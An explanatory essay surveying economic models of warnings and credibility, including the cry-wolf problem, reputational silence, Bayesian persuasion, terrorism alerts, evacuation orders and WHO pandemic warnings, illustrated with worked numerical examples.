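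The warner can't credibly report exact figures in this game, because if the audience believed them, the warner would add 10 to each. At most two messages can carry information: "low" for dangers below 30 and "high" for the rest. The audience spends 15 after "low" and 65 after "high". A warner who sees a danger of exactly 30 wants spending of 40, which is 25 away from either amount, so either message suits it equally. Up to five grades of warning could work if the warner wanted only 2 more than the audience, but no message would carry information if it wanted 25 more.

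### A liar who waits for high stakes

An audience often doesn't know what its warner wants. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied an audience that deals repeatedly with a sender who may be a friend, with the same aims, or an enemy, with opposite ones. The sender knows the truth, and the audience discovers it after acting. An enemy tells the truth while the stakes are low, to preserve its credibility, and deceives the audience when the stakes are high. A friend never lies, so one exposed lie proves that the sender is an enemy and ends its credibility.

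An enemy with two chances to deceive, worth $10 this year and $1,000 next year, will tell the truth this year, because a lie would expose it and forfeit the larger gain. A friend would also tell the truth, so a true report gives the audience no reason to trust the sender more. If the $1,000 chance came first, an enemy would lie, so a true report would prove that the sender was a friend. In an intermediate case, where a third of enemies would lie at the first chance, a true report raises the audience's trust from 40% to 50%.

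A long record of accurate small warnings is therefore weak evidence about the next big one. The audience should give little weight to occasions when a liar would have gained almost nothing by lying.

### Lies that pass for honest mistakes

One lie destroys the sender's credibility in that model because the sender never makes an honest mistake. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended the model to senders with noisy information, such as company insiders and financial gurus whose announcements move prices. When honest people are sometimes wrong, the public can't tell whether a false announcement was a lie. They found that opportunists can then manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

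The source with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate can illustrate this, again with a wolf in 1% of periods. An honest warner reports what its instruments show. An opportunist has the same instruments but sells fences, so it also warns in 10% of the periods when they show nothing. Its false-alarm rate is 14.5%, which is the 5% from instrument errors plus a tenth of the other 95%.

Each false alarm multiplies the odds that the warner is honest by 5/14.5, or about 0.34, and each correct silence multiplies them by 95/85.5, or about 1.11. The table starts with an 80% probability that the warner is honest and compares these instruments with perfect ones.

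| What the villagers have seen | Trust with perfect instruments | Trust with noisy instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 80% |
| One false alarm | 0% | 58% |
| One false alarm, then four correct silences | 0% | 68% |
| One false alarm, then ten correct silences | 0% | 80% |
| Three false alarms in a row | 0% | 14% |

At 80% trust, a warning from the noisy source means an 11.7% chance of a wolf, so villagers with a 10% threshold should run. After one false alarm, the next warning means only a 9.2% chance, and they should stay at home. If the source is then correctly silent four times, the chance implied by a warning rises back above 10%. An opportunist could therefore lie, behave well for a few periods and then lie again.

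An opportunist can regain trust by staying quiet after a false alarm only if villagers think its lies come at random. If they realise that opportunists lie low at such times, they should give little credit for the silence. An opportunist who does lie at random loses credibility in the long run, since the odds villagers give to its being honest typically halve about every 11 quiet periods. Those odds never reach zero, because an honest warner could have produced the same record by bad luck.

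A warning that comes true gives almost no evidence of whether the warner is honest or an opportunist. Both pass on genuine signals, so a hit multiplies the odds of honesty by 90/91. A hit was strong evidence in the earlier model because good and poor sources differed in how much they knew, whereas honest and opportunistic warners differ only in what they want.

The audience's low threshold for responding lets a dishonest warner raise many false alarms. Suppose a warner sees every wolf coming and adds nine false alarms for each real one. Over 10,000 periods with 100 wolves, the villagers would make 1,000 trips at $60 each, or $60,000 in total. Ignoring the warner would also cost them $60,000, from 100 attacks at $600 each. The warner benefits from 900 false alarms, and the villagers are no better off than if it had never spoken.

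Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, shows that a patient sender can come close to this kind of result even if everyone knows it would rather lie whenever it is believed. Senders in the model dislike lying to different degrees, and the audience doesn't know how much a given sender dislikes it. Each gains by imitating the sender that dislikes lying most, because audiences trust that sender most. A single exposed lie needn't end the relationship, because a sender with some scruples might also have told it. Pei calls the main result a proof of concept, since it covers only a special class of games.

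### Adversaries who wait out the warning

Unlike the wolves in the fable, terrorists and hackers can follow public warnings. In Kolb and Conitzer's model, an expert receives a noisy signal of whether an adversary can attack and decides whether to warn. The expert is tempted to exaggerate, and the adversary can delay an attack to make the expert look wrong.

When the adversary delays its attack, the audience tires of warnings faster, but the expert can also become more honest. Suppose the audience stops heeding warnings after six false alarms in a row. If the adversary attacks whenever it can, many well-founded warnings come true, and the expert can issue a few more on thin evidence without losing the audience. If the adversary waits, even the best warnings are often followed by no attack and count as false alarms. The expert then has less room for error, so it saves its warnings for strong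 evidence. Kolb and Conitzer show that both the expert and the audience can end up better off than they would be against an adversary who doesn't plan.

They also find cases where both benefit from the expert's ability to exaggerate, because exaggerated warnings lead to stronger defences and longer delays. An audience that punished every overstatement would lose that protection.

Bakshi and Pinker model a government that warns the public about a terrorist who may put off an attack during an alert. They find that the prospect of false alarms leads either to long unbroken alerts or to more attacks when the warning level is low, even though the government in their model is competent and has no political motives. Citizens therefore can't conclude that officials are exploiting fear just because an alert lasts for months without an attack. A fall in attacks also doesn't show that the terrorist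 has become weaker, because in this model a terrorist who is more ready to strike may attack less often.

Bakshi and Pinker recommend that governments decide on warnings and security deployments separately. *An Analysis of Short-Term Responses to Threats of Terrorism* (Pinker, 2007) compares the two. Warnings are fairly cheap, but false alarms weaken them. Trained guards can stop an attack directly, but they are expensive and have to be in the right place. A government that can send guards without raising the alert level can act on weak evidence without risking its credibility each time.

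When no attack follows an alert, both critics and defenders of the warning can easily claim to have been proved right. After one American holiday weekend passed without an attack, Maxwell, a retired Special Forces colonel, criticised pundits who said the government had cried wolf, and argued that the warnings may have prevented an attack. He may have been right, but anyone could make the same argument after any quiet alert, including one that officials invented. Evidence of a plot, such as an arrest or an intercepted order to postpone, would help to settle the matter, which a quiet weekend can't do alone.

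### An authority that pays less than the evacuees

Even a warner who is neither hostile nor selfish can exaggerate. In the evacuation game by Rigos and colleagues, an authority sees a signal that points to danger or safety and decides whether to order an evacuation. The authority and the evacuees both want to avoid deaths, but they may value a lost day's work differently.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a real threat and the signal is right 80% of the time. The risk is 31% after a danger signal and 2.7% after a safety signal. Evacuees lose 20% as much by leaving as by staying when the threat is real, so they want to leave only after a danger signal. The authority counts the loss from leaving as only 1% of the loss from staying, and it loses another 1% by giving the order. It therefore wants everyone out whenever the risk is above 2%, which is the case after either signal.

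If people always obeyed, the authority would always give the order. The risk after an order would then be only the original 10%, so people would stop obeying. In equilibrium, the authority gives the order after every danger signal and after 22% of safety signals, and people obey 59% of the time. The risk after an order is then exactly 20%, which leaves people indifferent between evacuating and staying.

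Both sides do worse than they would under honest orders. When a threat is real, people leave about half the time. If the authority could bind itself to give the order only after danger signals, everyone would obey, and people would leave in 80% of real threats.

Rigos and colleagues call this partial compliance the cry-wolf effect, although the game is played only once and nobody has heard a false alarm. People disobey because they know the authority's incentives. A researcher who found low compliance in a town with many false alarms might therefore blame those alarms, even if residents were reacting to the authority's motives.

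Better detection solves the problem. If the signal were right 85% of the time, the risk after a safety signal would fall to 1.9%, and the authority would no longer want to order people out. Evacuees would know this and obey every order. Doubling the cost of giving an order would also work, because the authority would then want people out only when the risk was above 3%. Rigos and colleagues prefer better detection because the extra cost is a waste, but in this example doubling the cost would still leave the authority better off. They also advise against unannounced drills unless the benefits outweigh the loss of credibility.

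Raising the cost of issuing warnings is a less dependable remedy when an enemy responds to them. Bakshi and Pinker find that a higher cost can lead a government to issue warnings more often.

### Is permanent distrust a credible threat?

The villagers might try to keep the boy honest by threatening never to believe him again after one lie. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, trace this strategy to the saying "Fool me once, shame on you. Fool me twice, shame on me." The strategy forms an equilibrium because once one side stops talking or listening, the other can't gain by continuing. But carrying out the threat would leave the villagers without a lookout and the boy without help, so both would then rather start again. A boy who foresees this has less to fear from lying.

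Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore require an agreement in which the two sides would never both prefer to move to an earlier or later stage of it. Under that condition, the audience can't get close to its best outcome, in which the warner always tells the truth and the audience uses the information only for its own benefit. It has to give the warner something in return. In their simplest example, the warner tells the truth and the audience sometimes does what the warner wants instead of what the information recommends. If the warner lies, the audience keeps listening and the warner goes back to telling the truth, but for a while the audience sometimes chooses the action the warner likes least.

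For the village, this could mean sending one person up the hill now and then to keep the boy company, at $10 an hour. If he raised a false alarm for fun, the villagers could punish him by cancelling the visits for a month but still run when he shouted, so the sheep wouldn't be left unguarded.

The result depends on the audience knowing what the warner wants. In Sobel's model of friends and enemies, the audience ignores an exposed liar because the lie shows that the warner is an enemy, and an offer to start again wouldn't change the enemy's aims. Permanent distrust is therefore believable in that model, but much less so between a government and its own weather service, which know each other's aims and need each other.

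Permanent distrust also works badly when honest warners make mistakes. An honest source with a 5% false-alarm rate has only a 10% chance of getting through 45 quiet periods without a false alarm, so an audience that never forgave one would end up distrusting nearly every such source.

### Telling motive from error

We would expect a warner that profits from alarm to err mostly on the side of alarm, but an honest warner with a low threshold for warning does too. A more revealing comparison is between the false alarms raised when the warner had something to gain and those raised when it didn't.

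Suppose half of all quiet periods fell just before a decision on an agency's budget, and nine of its ten false alarms came in those periods. If the agency's errors had nothing to do with its budget, the chance of at least nine falling in those periods would be only about 1%. This test can mislead when danger and profit rise together. A security company may see more suspicious traffic and sign up more customers in the same month, and the same problem affects the charge that AI companies profit from alarm. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that suspicion can also do harm, because an honest adviser may lie to avoid looking biased.

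Audiences can also look at what a warning costs the warner. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds to the cheap-talk model a cost that grows with the size of the lie, making the message a costly signal. However, a cost can separate honest warners from liars only if liars find it harder to bear.

A forfeit for false alarms deters liars without silencing honest warners only when honest warnings usually come true. Suppose any warner gains $100 if the audience acts and loses a $150 bond if the hazard doesn't occur. An honest warner who sees a 50% chance of the hazard expects to lose $75 of the bond, which is less than the $100 gain, so the warning is worth making. A liar who knows the chance is 1% expects to lose $148.50 and stays quiet. But if honest warnings come true only 15% of the time, the bond must be more than about $101 to deter the liar and less than about $118 to avoid silencing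 the honest warner. The range is even narrower for rarer hazards.

Warners can show sincerity more cheaply by protecting themselves. Suppose a farmer warns of a wolf and pays $60 to pen his own sheep, and an attack on them unpenned would cost him $600. If he believes the risk is 15%, penning them saves him $90 on average, so it is worth doing anyway. If he is lying and believes the risk is 1%, it saves him only $6 on average, so he loses $54 on the pretence. Unless he stood to gain more than $54 by alarming the villagers, they can take the penned sheep as evidence that he is sincere, though they still have to judge whether he is right.

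The best remedy is evidence the audience can check. Sobel considers senders who can prove that the truth is at or above some level, as a shepherd could by showing tracks. The shepherd with the strongest evidence shows it so that he isn't mistaken for one with less. The shepherd with the next strongest evidence then has the same reason to show his, and so on until everyone reveals what they know. The villagers should therefore discount a cry without tracks if tracks would have been easy to show.

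An intelligence agency may be unable to show its evidence without exposing an informant. Consulting a rival expert with the opposite bias helps only partly. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) models two perfectly informed senders with conflicting interests, who face larger penalties for bigger lies. The audience learns only part of what they know unless it interprets their messages in implausible ways. An agency with secret evidence would do better to show it to someone who gains nothing whether or not the public believes the warning, and who can tell the public whether the evidence supports it.

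## Why would an honest warner keep quiet?

An audience that guards against opportunists also gives honest warners a reason to hold back. The seller of fences raises extra alarms, so the audience grows a little more suspicious of a warner after every alarm, even if a wolf then appears, and less suspicious after every silence. An honest warner that wants people to listen next time may therefore say nothing when it sees danger.

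### The honest adviser and the alarmist

Morris turned this problem into a game. His own example is a social scientist who isn't racist but thinks that affirmative action is a poor policy, and who recommends it anyway to avoid looking racist. In terms of warnings, the players are an audience and an adviser who may be honest or an alarmist. They play as follows:

1. A danger is either real or not, with equal chances, and the adviser sees a signal of it that is sometimes wrong.
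2. The adviser warns or gives the all-clear.
3. The audience chooses how much to protect itself, from 0 to 1.
4. Everyone learns whether the danger was real, and the audience revises its trust in the adviser.
5. The same adviser and audience play a second and final round with a new danger.

The audience's ideal level of protection is 1 if the danger is real and 0 if it isn't, and its loss is the square of the gap between the level it chooses and that ideal. It therefore does best by setting protection equal to the probability of danger. An honest adviser shares the audience's losses, while an alarmist wants as much protection as possible. Either adviser may care more about one of the two rounds than the other.

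In the final round nobody has a reputation left to protect, so the honest adviser tells the truth and the alarmist always warns. The audience responds more to a warning from an adviser it trusts, so an honest adviser wants to enter that round with as much trust as possible.

If first-round messages carry any information, the alarmist must warn more often than the honest adviser. Otherwise warning would not hurt the alarmist's reputation, and the alarmist would warn every time. A warning therefore lowers trust whether or not the danger turns out to be real.

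Suppose the signal is right 75% of the time, the audience starts with 50% trust and the alarmist cares equally about both rounds, in which case it always warns. If the honest adviser tells the truth, trust changes like this:

| First-round message | Trust if the danger was real | Trust if it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 43% | 20% |
| All-clear | 100% | 100% |

Even a correct warning lowers trust in the adviser somewhat, because an alarmist warns of every real danger, while an honest adviser warns of only three in four. An all-clear proves that the adviser is honest, even if it turns out to be wrong, because an alarmist never gives one.

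Suppose an honest adviser sees a sign of danger and thinks the right level of protection is 0.75. A warning would raise protection to 0.58, and an all-clear would lower it to 0.25. Warning cuts the expected loss in this round by 0.22. A false all-clear cuts the expected loss in the next round by about 0.019, because the audience will then trust the adviser completely. So the adviser should warn unless the next round matters more than about 12 times as much as this one.

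Beyond that point the audience learns nothing in the first round. Honest advisers would not keep quiet only some of the time, because the audience would then read less into an all-clear, a false one would do less damage, and they would have even more reason to give it. In this example, once the next round matters more than about 12 times as much as the first, no equilibrium carries any information, and the audience's estimate stays at 50% whatever it hears.

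Morris points out that advisers keep quiet to protect their reputations only when the current decision is fairly unimportant, which is when silence does the least harm. This is not very reassuring for rare hazards, because an adviser who saves their credibility for a catastrophe will keep quiet about lesser dangers, the only cases in which the audience could have tested the adviser's hit rate.

The audience's suspicion also has benefits, because fear of losing trust can restrain an alarmist and the adviser's record can help show whether the adviser is honest. Morris finds that these benefits may be larger or smaller than the harm from silencing honest advisers. If the second round had a new audience that knew nothing of the first, both honest advisers and alarmists could warn freely.

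The result also depends on everyone knowing which way a bad adviser leans. In the models of Sobel and of Benabou and Laroque, a bad adviser wants the opposite of what the audience wants, so telling the truth never makes an honest adviser look bad. If there are only two possible signals and the audience fears complacent advisers as much as alarmists, an honest adviser can safely report either signal. With finer grades of danger, Morris expects reports to cluster in the middle. Advisers who can later prove what they saw don't have this problem, and those who dislike lying for its own sake are more likely to speak up.

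### When the audience can walk away

In Morris's game, the audience always listens to the adviser. In *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), the adviser is a car mechanic and the audience can leave. The mechanic's concern for reputation then destroys all the value of the relationship. Wolitzky's lecture slides, *Reputation in Markets* (2024), give the argument step by step.

Each motorist visits the mechanic once, with a car that is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine. A dishonest mechanic always replaces the engine. Motorists can see which repairs earlier customers got, but not which ones they needed. Suppose the right repair is worth $100 to the motorist and the wrong one costs the motorist $150, and an honest mechanic has the same payoffs.

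Suppose motorists start with a 10% suspicion that the mechanic is dishonest. Each engine replacement doubles the odds that he is, and motorists should stay away once their suspicion passes 80%, which happens after six replacements in a row. If an honest mechanic has already made five and the next car also needs a new engine, he can replace it and lose all his future business, or do a useless tune-up and prove that he is honest. He will do the tune-up if each later customer matters to him at least 71% as much as the one before.

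But the sixth motorist can foresee that after five replacements, the honest mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs. That is wrong half the time and costs the motorist $25 on average, so the motorist stays away. The fifth motorist can then reason the same way about four replacements, and so on back to the first. As a result, nobody ever hires the mechanic, even though everyone was 90% sure he was honest.

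This version of the argument assumes that motorists would always hire a mechanic they knew to be honest. Wolitzky explains that without this assumption they may sometimes hire him, but the most an honest mechanic can earn still shrinks towards zero as he becomes more patient.

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine worked out which other games have this problem in *When is Reputation Bad?* (2008). The table compares their main conditions with the case of public warnings.

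| Condition | At the garage | For public warnings |
|---|---|---|
| The audience can leave, and leaving hides what the adviser does next | Motorists go elsewhere | Mostly fails, because people who ignore a siren still hear it and see what follows |
| Each member of the audience thinks only about the present | Each motorist visits once | Holds for tourists but not for a town |
| Good advice can look like bad advice | Some cars do need engines | Holds, because honest warners raise alarms too |
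| The adviser can look better by giving worse advice | A useless tune-up | Holds, because the warner can keep quiet |
| Few advisers would be honest at any cost | Assumed | Fails for an automatic siren, uncertain for people |

A weather service is therefore unlikely to lose its whole audience in this way. Residents who stop obeying its warnings can still compare them with the weather, and they will need the service for years. Ely and Välimäki found that the loss can be avoided when every party has long-run aims. A consultant who briefs ministers in private is more at risk, because a minister who doesn't hire the consultant never learns what the warning would have been.

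Ely and colleagues show that the collapse can still happen when motorists get imperfect information about whether earlier repairs worked. Advisers who would be honest regardless of the effect on their reputations help prevent this only if the audience thinks they are common enough. In the dollar example, motorists will always hire the mechanic if they think there is at least a 20% chance that he makes the right repair whatever it does to his reputation.

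In practice, experts can lose business by delivering bad news. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of vehicle emission inspections in California, found that motorists were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. This doesn't show that customers suspected dishonesty, because motorists who only wanted a pass would behave the same way.

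### Keeping quiet to look competent

A warner whose honesty nobody doubts may still keep quiet to protect its reputation for competence. Suppose a hazard comes in 1% of periods. A competent warner has the familiar 90% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate, and an incompetent one has a 50% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. The audience is 80% sure that this warner is competent, and the warner knows no more than that about its own ability. If the audience takes every report at face value, it will end up with this much trust:

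| What the warner did | The hazard came | It didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Warned | 88% | 67% |
| Kept quiet | 44% | 81% |

Unlike Morris's adviser, this warner gains trust from a correct warning. But when its instruments show danger, the chance of the hazard is still only 12%, so it would have 69% trust on average if it warned and 76% if it stayed silent. Villagers who want to be warned whenever the chance is at least 10% would want a warning here, but a warner who cares only about looking competent would speak only if the chance were at least 25%.

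So the audience can't expect honest reports from such a warner. *Reputational Cheap Talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) reaches a general version of this result. Hörner and Onuchic explain in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) that speakers who want to seem expert lean towards what the listener already believes, which rules out full honesty in most settings. When a hazard is rare, the listener already believes that nothing will happen, so the warner keeps quiet about moderate evidence of danger and speaks up only when the evidence is strong enough to justify risking their reputation.

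The desire to look competent can also lead to exaggeration. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, studied managers who want to seem quick to learn. Competent people have better information and so revise their estimates more, which makes a large change of mind look like a sign of ability. In the example above, a warner known to be competent would move from 1% to 15% on seeing signs of danger, and one known to be incompetent would move only to 5%. Someone whose evidence justifies 5% could announce 15% to pass as competent. Later in a career the incentive reverses, because a large change of mind suggests that earlier judgements were wrong.

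Which force is stronger probably depends on when the audience judges the warning. An exaggerated warning will probably soon count as a false alarm if the outcome will be known next week, but if it won't be known for decades, the warner can enjoy a reputation for insight in the meantime.

Hörner and Onuchic find that competition can make experts honest. In their model, a judge has to choose between an expert, who knows the truth, and a quack, who knows nothing. Both just want to be chosen. The leading application is people choosing between the answers of two chatbots. The judge has rough information of her own. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and the judge can tell that today's level is between 75 and 95. If one speaker says 90 and the other says 40, she knows the second is the quack. If they say 90 and 80, she can't tell, and in the best equilibrium she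 picks 90 because it is further from the middle of the scale.

This rule keeps the expert honest by removing the advantage of shading reports towards the middle. If the judge broke such ties by tossing a coin, speakers would start shading their reports again. When some levels of danger are more likely than others, the expert still tells the truth in the equilibrium that is best for the judge, but the quack may avoid extreme claims. The result applies when the audience can choose between rival sources and rule out some false claims, so it doesn't cover a village that relies on one shepherd and can't see the hill.

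### Who has most to lose from a warning?

One might expect well-known experts to speak most freely, since their reputations can survive a mistake. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, give conditions under which they are the most cautious. An expert recommends either a safe option, which reveals nothing about the expert, or a risky one, whose success or failure everyone can see if the client goes ahead. The expert recommends the risky option when its chance of success is above:

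cost of a failure / (gain from a success + cost of a failure)

Suppose a success would bring a junior expert $20,000 in future work and a failure would cost $10,000. The junior should speak up when the chance of success is above 33%. A senior expert, already widely admired, might gain only $5,000 from a success and lose $30,000 from a failure, and so should speak up only when the chance is above 86%. A $25,000 bonus for success would lower the senior's threshold to 50%.

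Lukyanov and Vlasova also mention that clients follow senior advice more often, which makes failures more visible. This does not change the threshold in their formula, because successes become more visible in the same proportion. Seniors' caution comes entirely from the balance between gains and losses, and they acknowledge that with a different balance seniors could be bolder than juniors.

The model is a better fit for a scientist who can avoid a topic altogether than for an official forecaster. If a forecaster says nothing and a flood comes, everyone sees the miss, so silence isn't safe. A large enough penalty for misses could make a senior forecaster warn too readily.

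An expert may also hold back because the audience would test the advice too thoroughly. *Endogenous Vindication*, Lukyanov and Vlasova's reworking of a 2025 paper, models this with a project that can't start without the expert's approval and succeeds only if the client works at it. In village terms, suppose there is a wolf on the hill after 90% of a good shepherd's reports and 60% of a poor one's, and the villagers think there is a 50% chance that theirs is good. If they find the wolf, their trust rises to 60%. If they find nothing, their trust falls further the harder they looked. It drops to 44% after a search that would find half of all wolves, and to 29% after one that would find 90% of them.

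With cheaper lanterns, the villagers would search more thoroughly and each report would be more useful, but finding nothing would also damage the shepherd's credibility more. If a fall in trust hurts him more than an equal rise helps him, he may stop reporting, leaving the villagers worse off than before. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that this can happen in a range of cases, not that it usually does. In their model, making the walk up the hill easier without changing how thoroughly the villagers search never reduces the number of reports.

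Experts can also protect themselves by being vague. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, compares plain advice, such as "leave", with conditional advice, such as "leave if the river passes three metres". Only a competent expert knows a condition that predicts the danger. In one case of his model, plain advice is right half the time and leaves trust at 50%. Conditional advice is right 70% of the time, but it raises trust to 64% if right and lowers it to 17% if wrong. An expert who is afraid enough of losing trust will leave out the condition, even though the audience would do better with it.

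### Do scientists hold back?

The best-known evidence of such restraint comes from climate science. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) compared past projections with later outcomes and argued that scientists had tended to underestimate several effects of warming. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to scientific norms such as restraint and objectivity.

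Climate projections that turned out too low are weak evidence for the formal models. In those models, scientists privately expect something worse than they report, and they hold back because of what the audience would think of them. But a projection can also be too low because a climate model leaves out a process that nobody understands yet. Or a scientist may consider restraint part of good science, and would then give the same cautious figure anonymously. Comparing projections with the observed climate can't distinguish between these explanations, or between a fear of seeming biased and a fear of seeming incompetent. Several low projections from one research community, all about the same planet, are also far from independent tests.

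A better test would ask the same scientists for signed and anonymous estimates of the same hazard. Consistently higher anonymous estimates would be good evidence of self-censorship. Comparing the gap between the two estimates across careers could then help show the reason. In Morris's model, an adviser with no future advice to give has no reason to hide a danger, so scientists close to retirement should show the smallest gap. If eminence makes experts cautious, as in Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, the gap should be largest among the most admired. Prendergast and Stole's model suggests that young scientists might even give higher figures under their own names than anonymously.

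## Where should a warner set its alarm threshold?

Every warner has to decide how strong its evidence must be before it raises an alarm. If everyone in the audience has the same cost-loss threshold and always obeys, the warner should use that threshold too. The best threshold changes if the warner wants people to act on weaker evidence than they would choose to, or if false alarms make them stop obeying.

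### The most alarms a rational audience will obey

Suppose a hazard comes in 10% of periods, and the audience acts only when it thinks the probability of the hazard is at least 25%. The source knows whether the hazard is coming and wants the audience to act as often as possible. If the source never warned, the audience would never act, because 10% is below its 25% threshold. If the source warned before every hazard and at no other time, the audience would act in 10% of periods.

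The source can get more action by publishing a rule for when it will warn and binding itself to follow it. It should warn in every dangerous period and add false alarms until a warning means exactly a 25% chance of the hazard. If p is the probability of the hazard and t is the audience's threshold, the highest false-alarm rate it can afford is:

p × (1 − t) / (t × (1 − p))

In this example, 10 of every 100 periods are dangerous. The source warns in all 10 and in one third of the safe periods, or 30 of 90. Although 75% of its 40 warnings are false alarms, a rational audience obeys them all, because each warning means a 25% chance of the hazard, which is high enough to justify acting.

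Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. The audience knows the rule, so the source deceives nobody, but the source gets all the benefit and the audience gets none. Suppose protection costs $25 and prevents a $100 loss. Obeying 40 warnings, 10 of them real, costs $1,000, the same as suffering all 10 losses. Obeying a source that warned only of real hazards would cost $250.

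The rule fails if the source can break it. In a safe period when the rule requires silence, the source would gain by warning anyway, and the audience couldn't tell that it had broken the rule. The source would then warn in every period, so a warning would leave the audience's estimate of the danger at the original 10%, and the audience would ignore it. The source needs commitment, a way to bind itself in advance, such as an automatic siren whose settings outsiders can inspect.

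### Can reputation replace commitment?

A source that wants people to believe its future warnings has a reason to keep to its rule for when to warn. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) studies how strong this incentive is. Its example is a construction firm that advises a series of mayors on whether to approve its projects, but the reasoning also applies to warnings. In the model, the source faces a new audience in each period, and each audience knows all the past warnings and what followed them.

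If one false alarm would end all trust in the source, a patient enough source will tell the truth. When the hazard has a 10% chance of occurring in each period, the formula requires each period to matter to the source at least 91% as much as the one before. When the chance is 1%, the figure rises to 99%, because an honest source would get people to act so rarely that it has little to lose by lying once.

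Best and Quigley also show that such a source can't do better than telling the truth. A source that raises false alarms in a third of safe periods must be equally willing to warn or keep quiet in those periods, because otherwise it would always choose the option it preferred. Audiences must therefore ignore it after a false alarm for long enough to cancel its gain. On average it gets action in at most 10% of periods instead of 40%, and both sides lose while audiences distrust it.

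They call their remedy a "Coin and Cup". For example, the source could secretly roll a die before each decision and show it after the audience has acted. The source's rule might be to warn in a safe period only if the die shows one or two. Everyone can then check that the source followed the rule, so nobody has to punish a false alarm that the rule required. A patient source can get the full 40% this way if the audience later learns exactly what the source knew.

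A source that warns many places at once may not need to randomize its warnings. If 100 villages are in danger and 900 are safe, the villagers can count the false alarms afterwards and check whether there were more than 300.

A warner can set a low threshold and still be honest. Best and Quigley call a strategy honest if the source's information completely determines its message, so "warn whenever the chance is above 5%" qualifies. Reputation can support such a rule if people can later see the evidence behind each alarm. If they see only whether the hazard occurred, they can't tell an alarm that met the threshold from one that didn't.

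### When people remember only the warnings

Sometimes an audience knows how often a source has warned but never learns which warnings were justified. If the source has warned in 40% of periods, the audience can't tell whether it warned in every dangerous period or at random. In *Marginal Reputation*, Luo and Wolitzky (2025) asked when a source can build a reputation under these conditions.

The answer depends on where the source would place its warnings if it had to issue a fixed number of them. If warnings cost it nothing, it has no reason to place them in dangerous periods. But suppose each false alarm costs it $1 and 10 of 100 periods are dangerous. Issuing 40 warnings at random would produce 36 false alarms on average, while the rule, which covers all 10 dangerous periods, would produce 30. Following the rule saves the source $6 on average, so an audience that sees warnings in 40% of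 periods can infer that they include all the dangerous ones.

If a source found true warnings harder to issue than false ones, as it might if officials had to defy a powerful industry to give them, it would warn during safe periods first. A high rate of warnings would then give the audience no reason to act.

Luo and Wolitzky's result also requires a patient source and an audience that thinks the source might have bound itself to the rule. A self-interested source then gains by imitating one that is bound. Best and Quigley leave out this possibility, which is why their source can't do better than telling the truth. In Pei's model of sources that dislike lying, a patient source can also do as well as if it were bound to a rule, but Luo and Wolitzky point out that this is only one of many equilibria. A warner that hasn't bound itself can therefore still benefit if its audience believes that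 some warners really do follow their published rules.

### Misreporting to protect later influence

A public agency may distort its warnings even if it wants to prevent harm. In *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, Alizamir, De Véricourt and Wang (2020) model an agency, like the World Health Organization (WHO), that gets early private information about a series of threats. Each time, the agency decides whether to warn, and a stakeholder such as a national government decides whether to act. The stakeholder then compares the warning with what happened and revises the agency's reputation, which is the stakeholder's belief about how accurate the agency's information is.

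The best policy depends on that reputation:

- **Low:** the agency plays down the threat, and does so more as its reputation improves.
- **Moderate:** it reports everything it knows.
- **High:** it sometimes exaggerates, and does so more as its reputation gets worse.

The distortion is therefore greatest just outside the moderate range. A small change in reputation could lead an agency that understates threats to report them candidly, or lead a candid agency to exaggerate them.

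Misreporting can protect a warner's reputation. In a simple example, a competent warner has a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, an incompetent one has rates of 50% and 10%, and the audience is 80% sure its warner is competent. If the warner reports what its instruments show, a miss lowers that trust to 44% and a false alarm lowers it to 67%. If everyone knows that the warner holds back half of its warnings, a miss lowers trust only to 75%, because the silence may have been deliberate. If everyone knows instead that it also warns in a fifth of the periods when its instruments show nothing, a false alarm lowers trust only to 77%.

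Neither policy raises trust on average, because trust also rises less often or by less when the warner is right. Both policies make trust steadier, which helps an agency that would lose its influence if trust fell slightly. The example doesn't show why the direction of the distortion depends on reputation. That result comes from solving the whole repeated game.

Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the H1N1 flu epidemic in 2009 and of playing down Ebola in 2014. This sequence fits the model, in which an agency with a high reputation might exaggerate, lose credibility and then understate the next threat. But WHO may instead have misread the evidence twice, or overcorrected after criticism. In *Warning against a pandemic*, De Véricourt calls misreading the most immediate explanation and says that only robust statistical studies could test the model's account.

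WHO declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on January 30, 2020, about a month after the outbreak began. In *COVID-19*, an interview about their work, Alizamir and colleagues note that an agency has a reason to wait for more evidence, because a well-supported alert is more credible. They also note that WHO depended on China for information, so the delay alone can't show why WHO waited.

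When panic could itself cause the disaster, as in a bank run, people can benefit from waiting for an alert. Basak and Zhou (2025) design a "timely disaster alert" that promptly warns of impending disasters. People then do best to wait for the alert and follow it, so nobody has reason to run before it is issued. An agency that held back warnings to protect its reputation would eliminate this benefit.

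### Raising the threshold to keep people listening

All of these audiences are rational, but real ones may obey fewer warnings simply because many of them are false. Roulston and Smith put this into the cost-loss model. Let w be the probability at which the forecaster warns, c the cost-loss ratio and q the share of people who obey. If forecast probabilities are accurate and spread evenly between zero and one, the average cost, as a share of the loss, is:

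½ + q × c × (1 − w) − q × (1 − w²) / 2

The first term is the average loss if nobody protects themselves, the second is the cost of protection and the third is the loss that protection prevents. If q never changes, the best threshold is the cost-loss ratio, so w = c. But a lower threshold means more false alarms, so Roulston and Smith try q = w, which means that 60% of people obey if the threshold is 60%. The best threshold is then:

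w = (2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)) / 3

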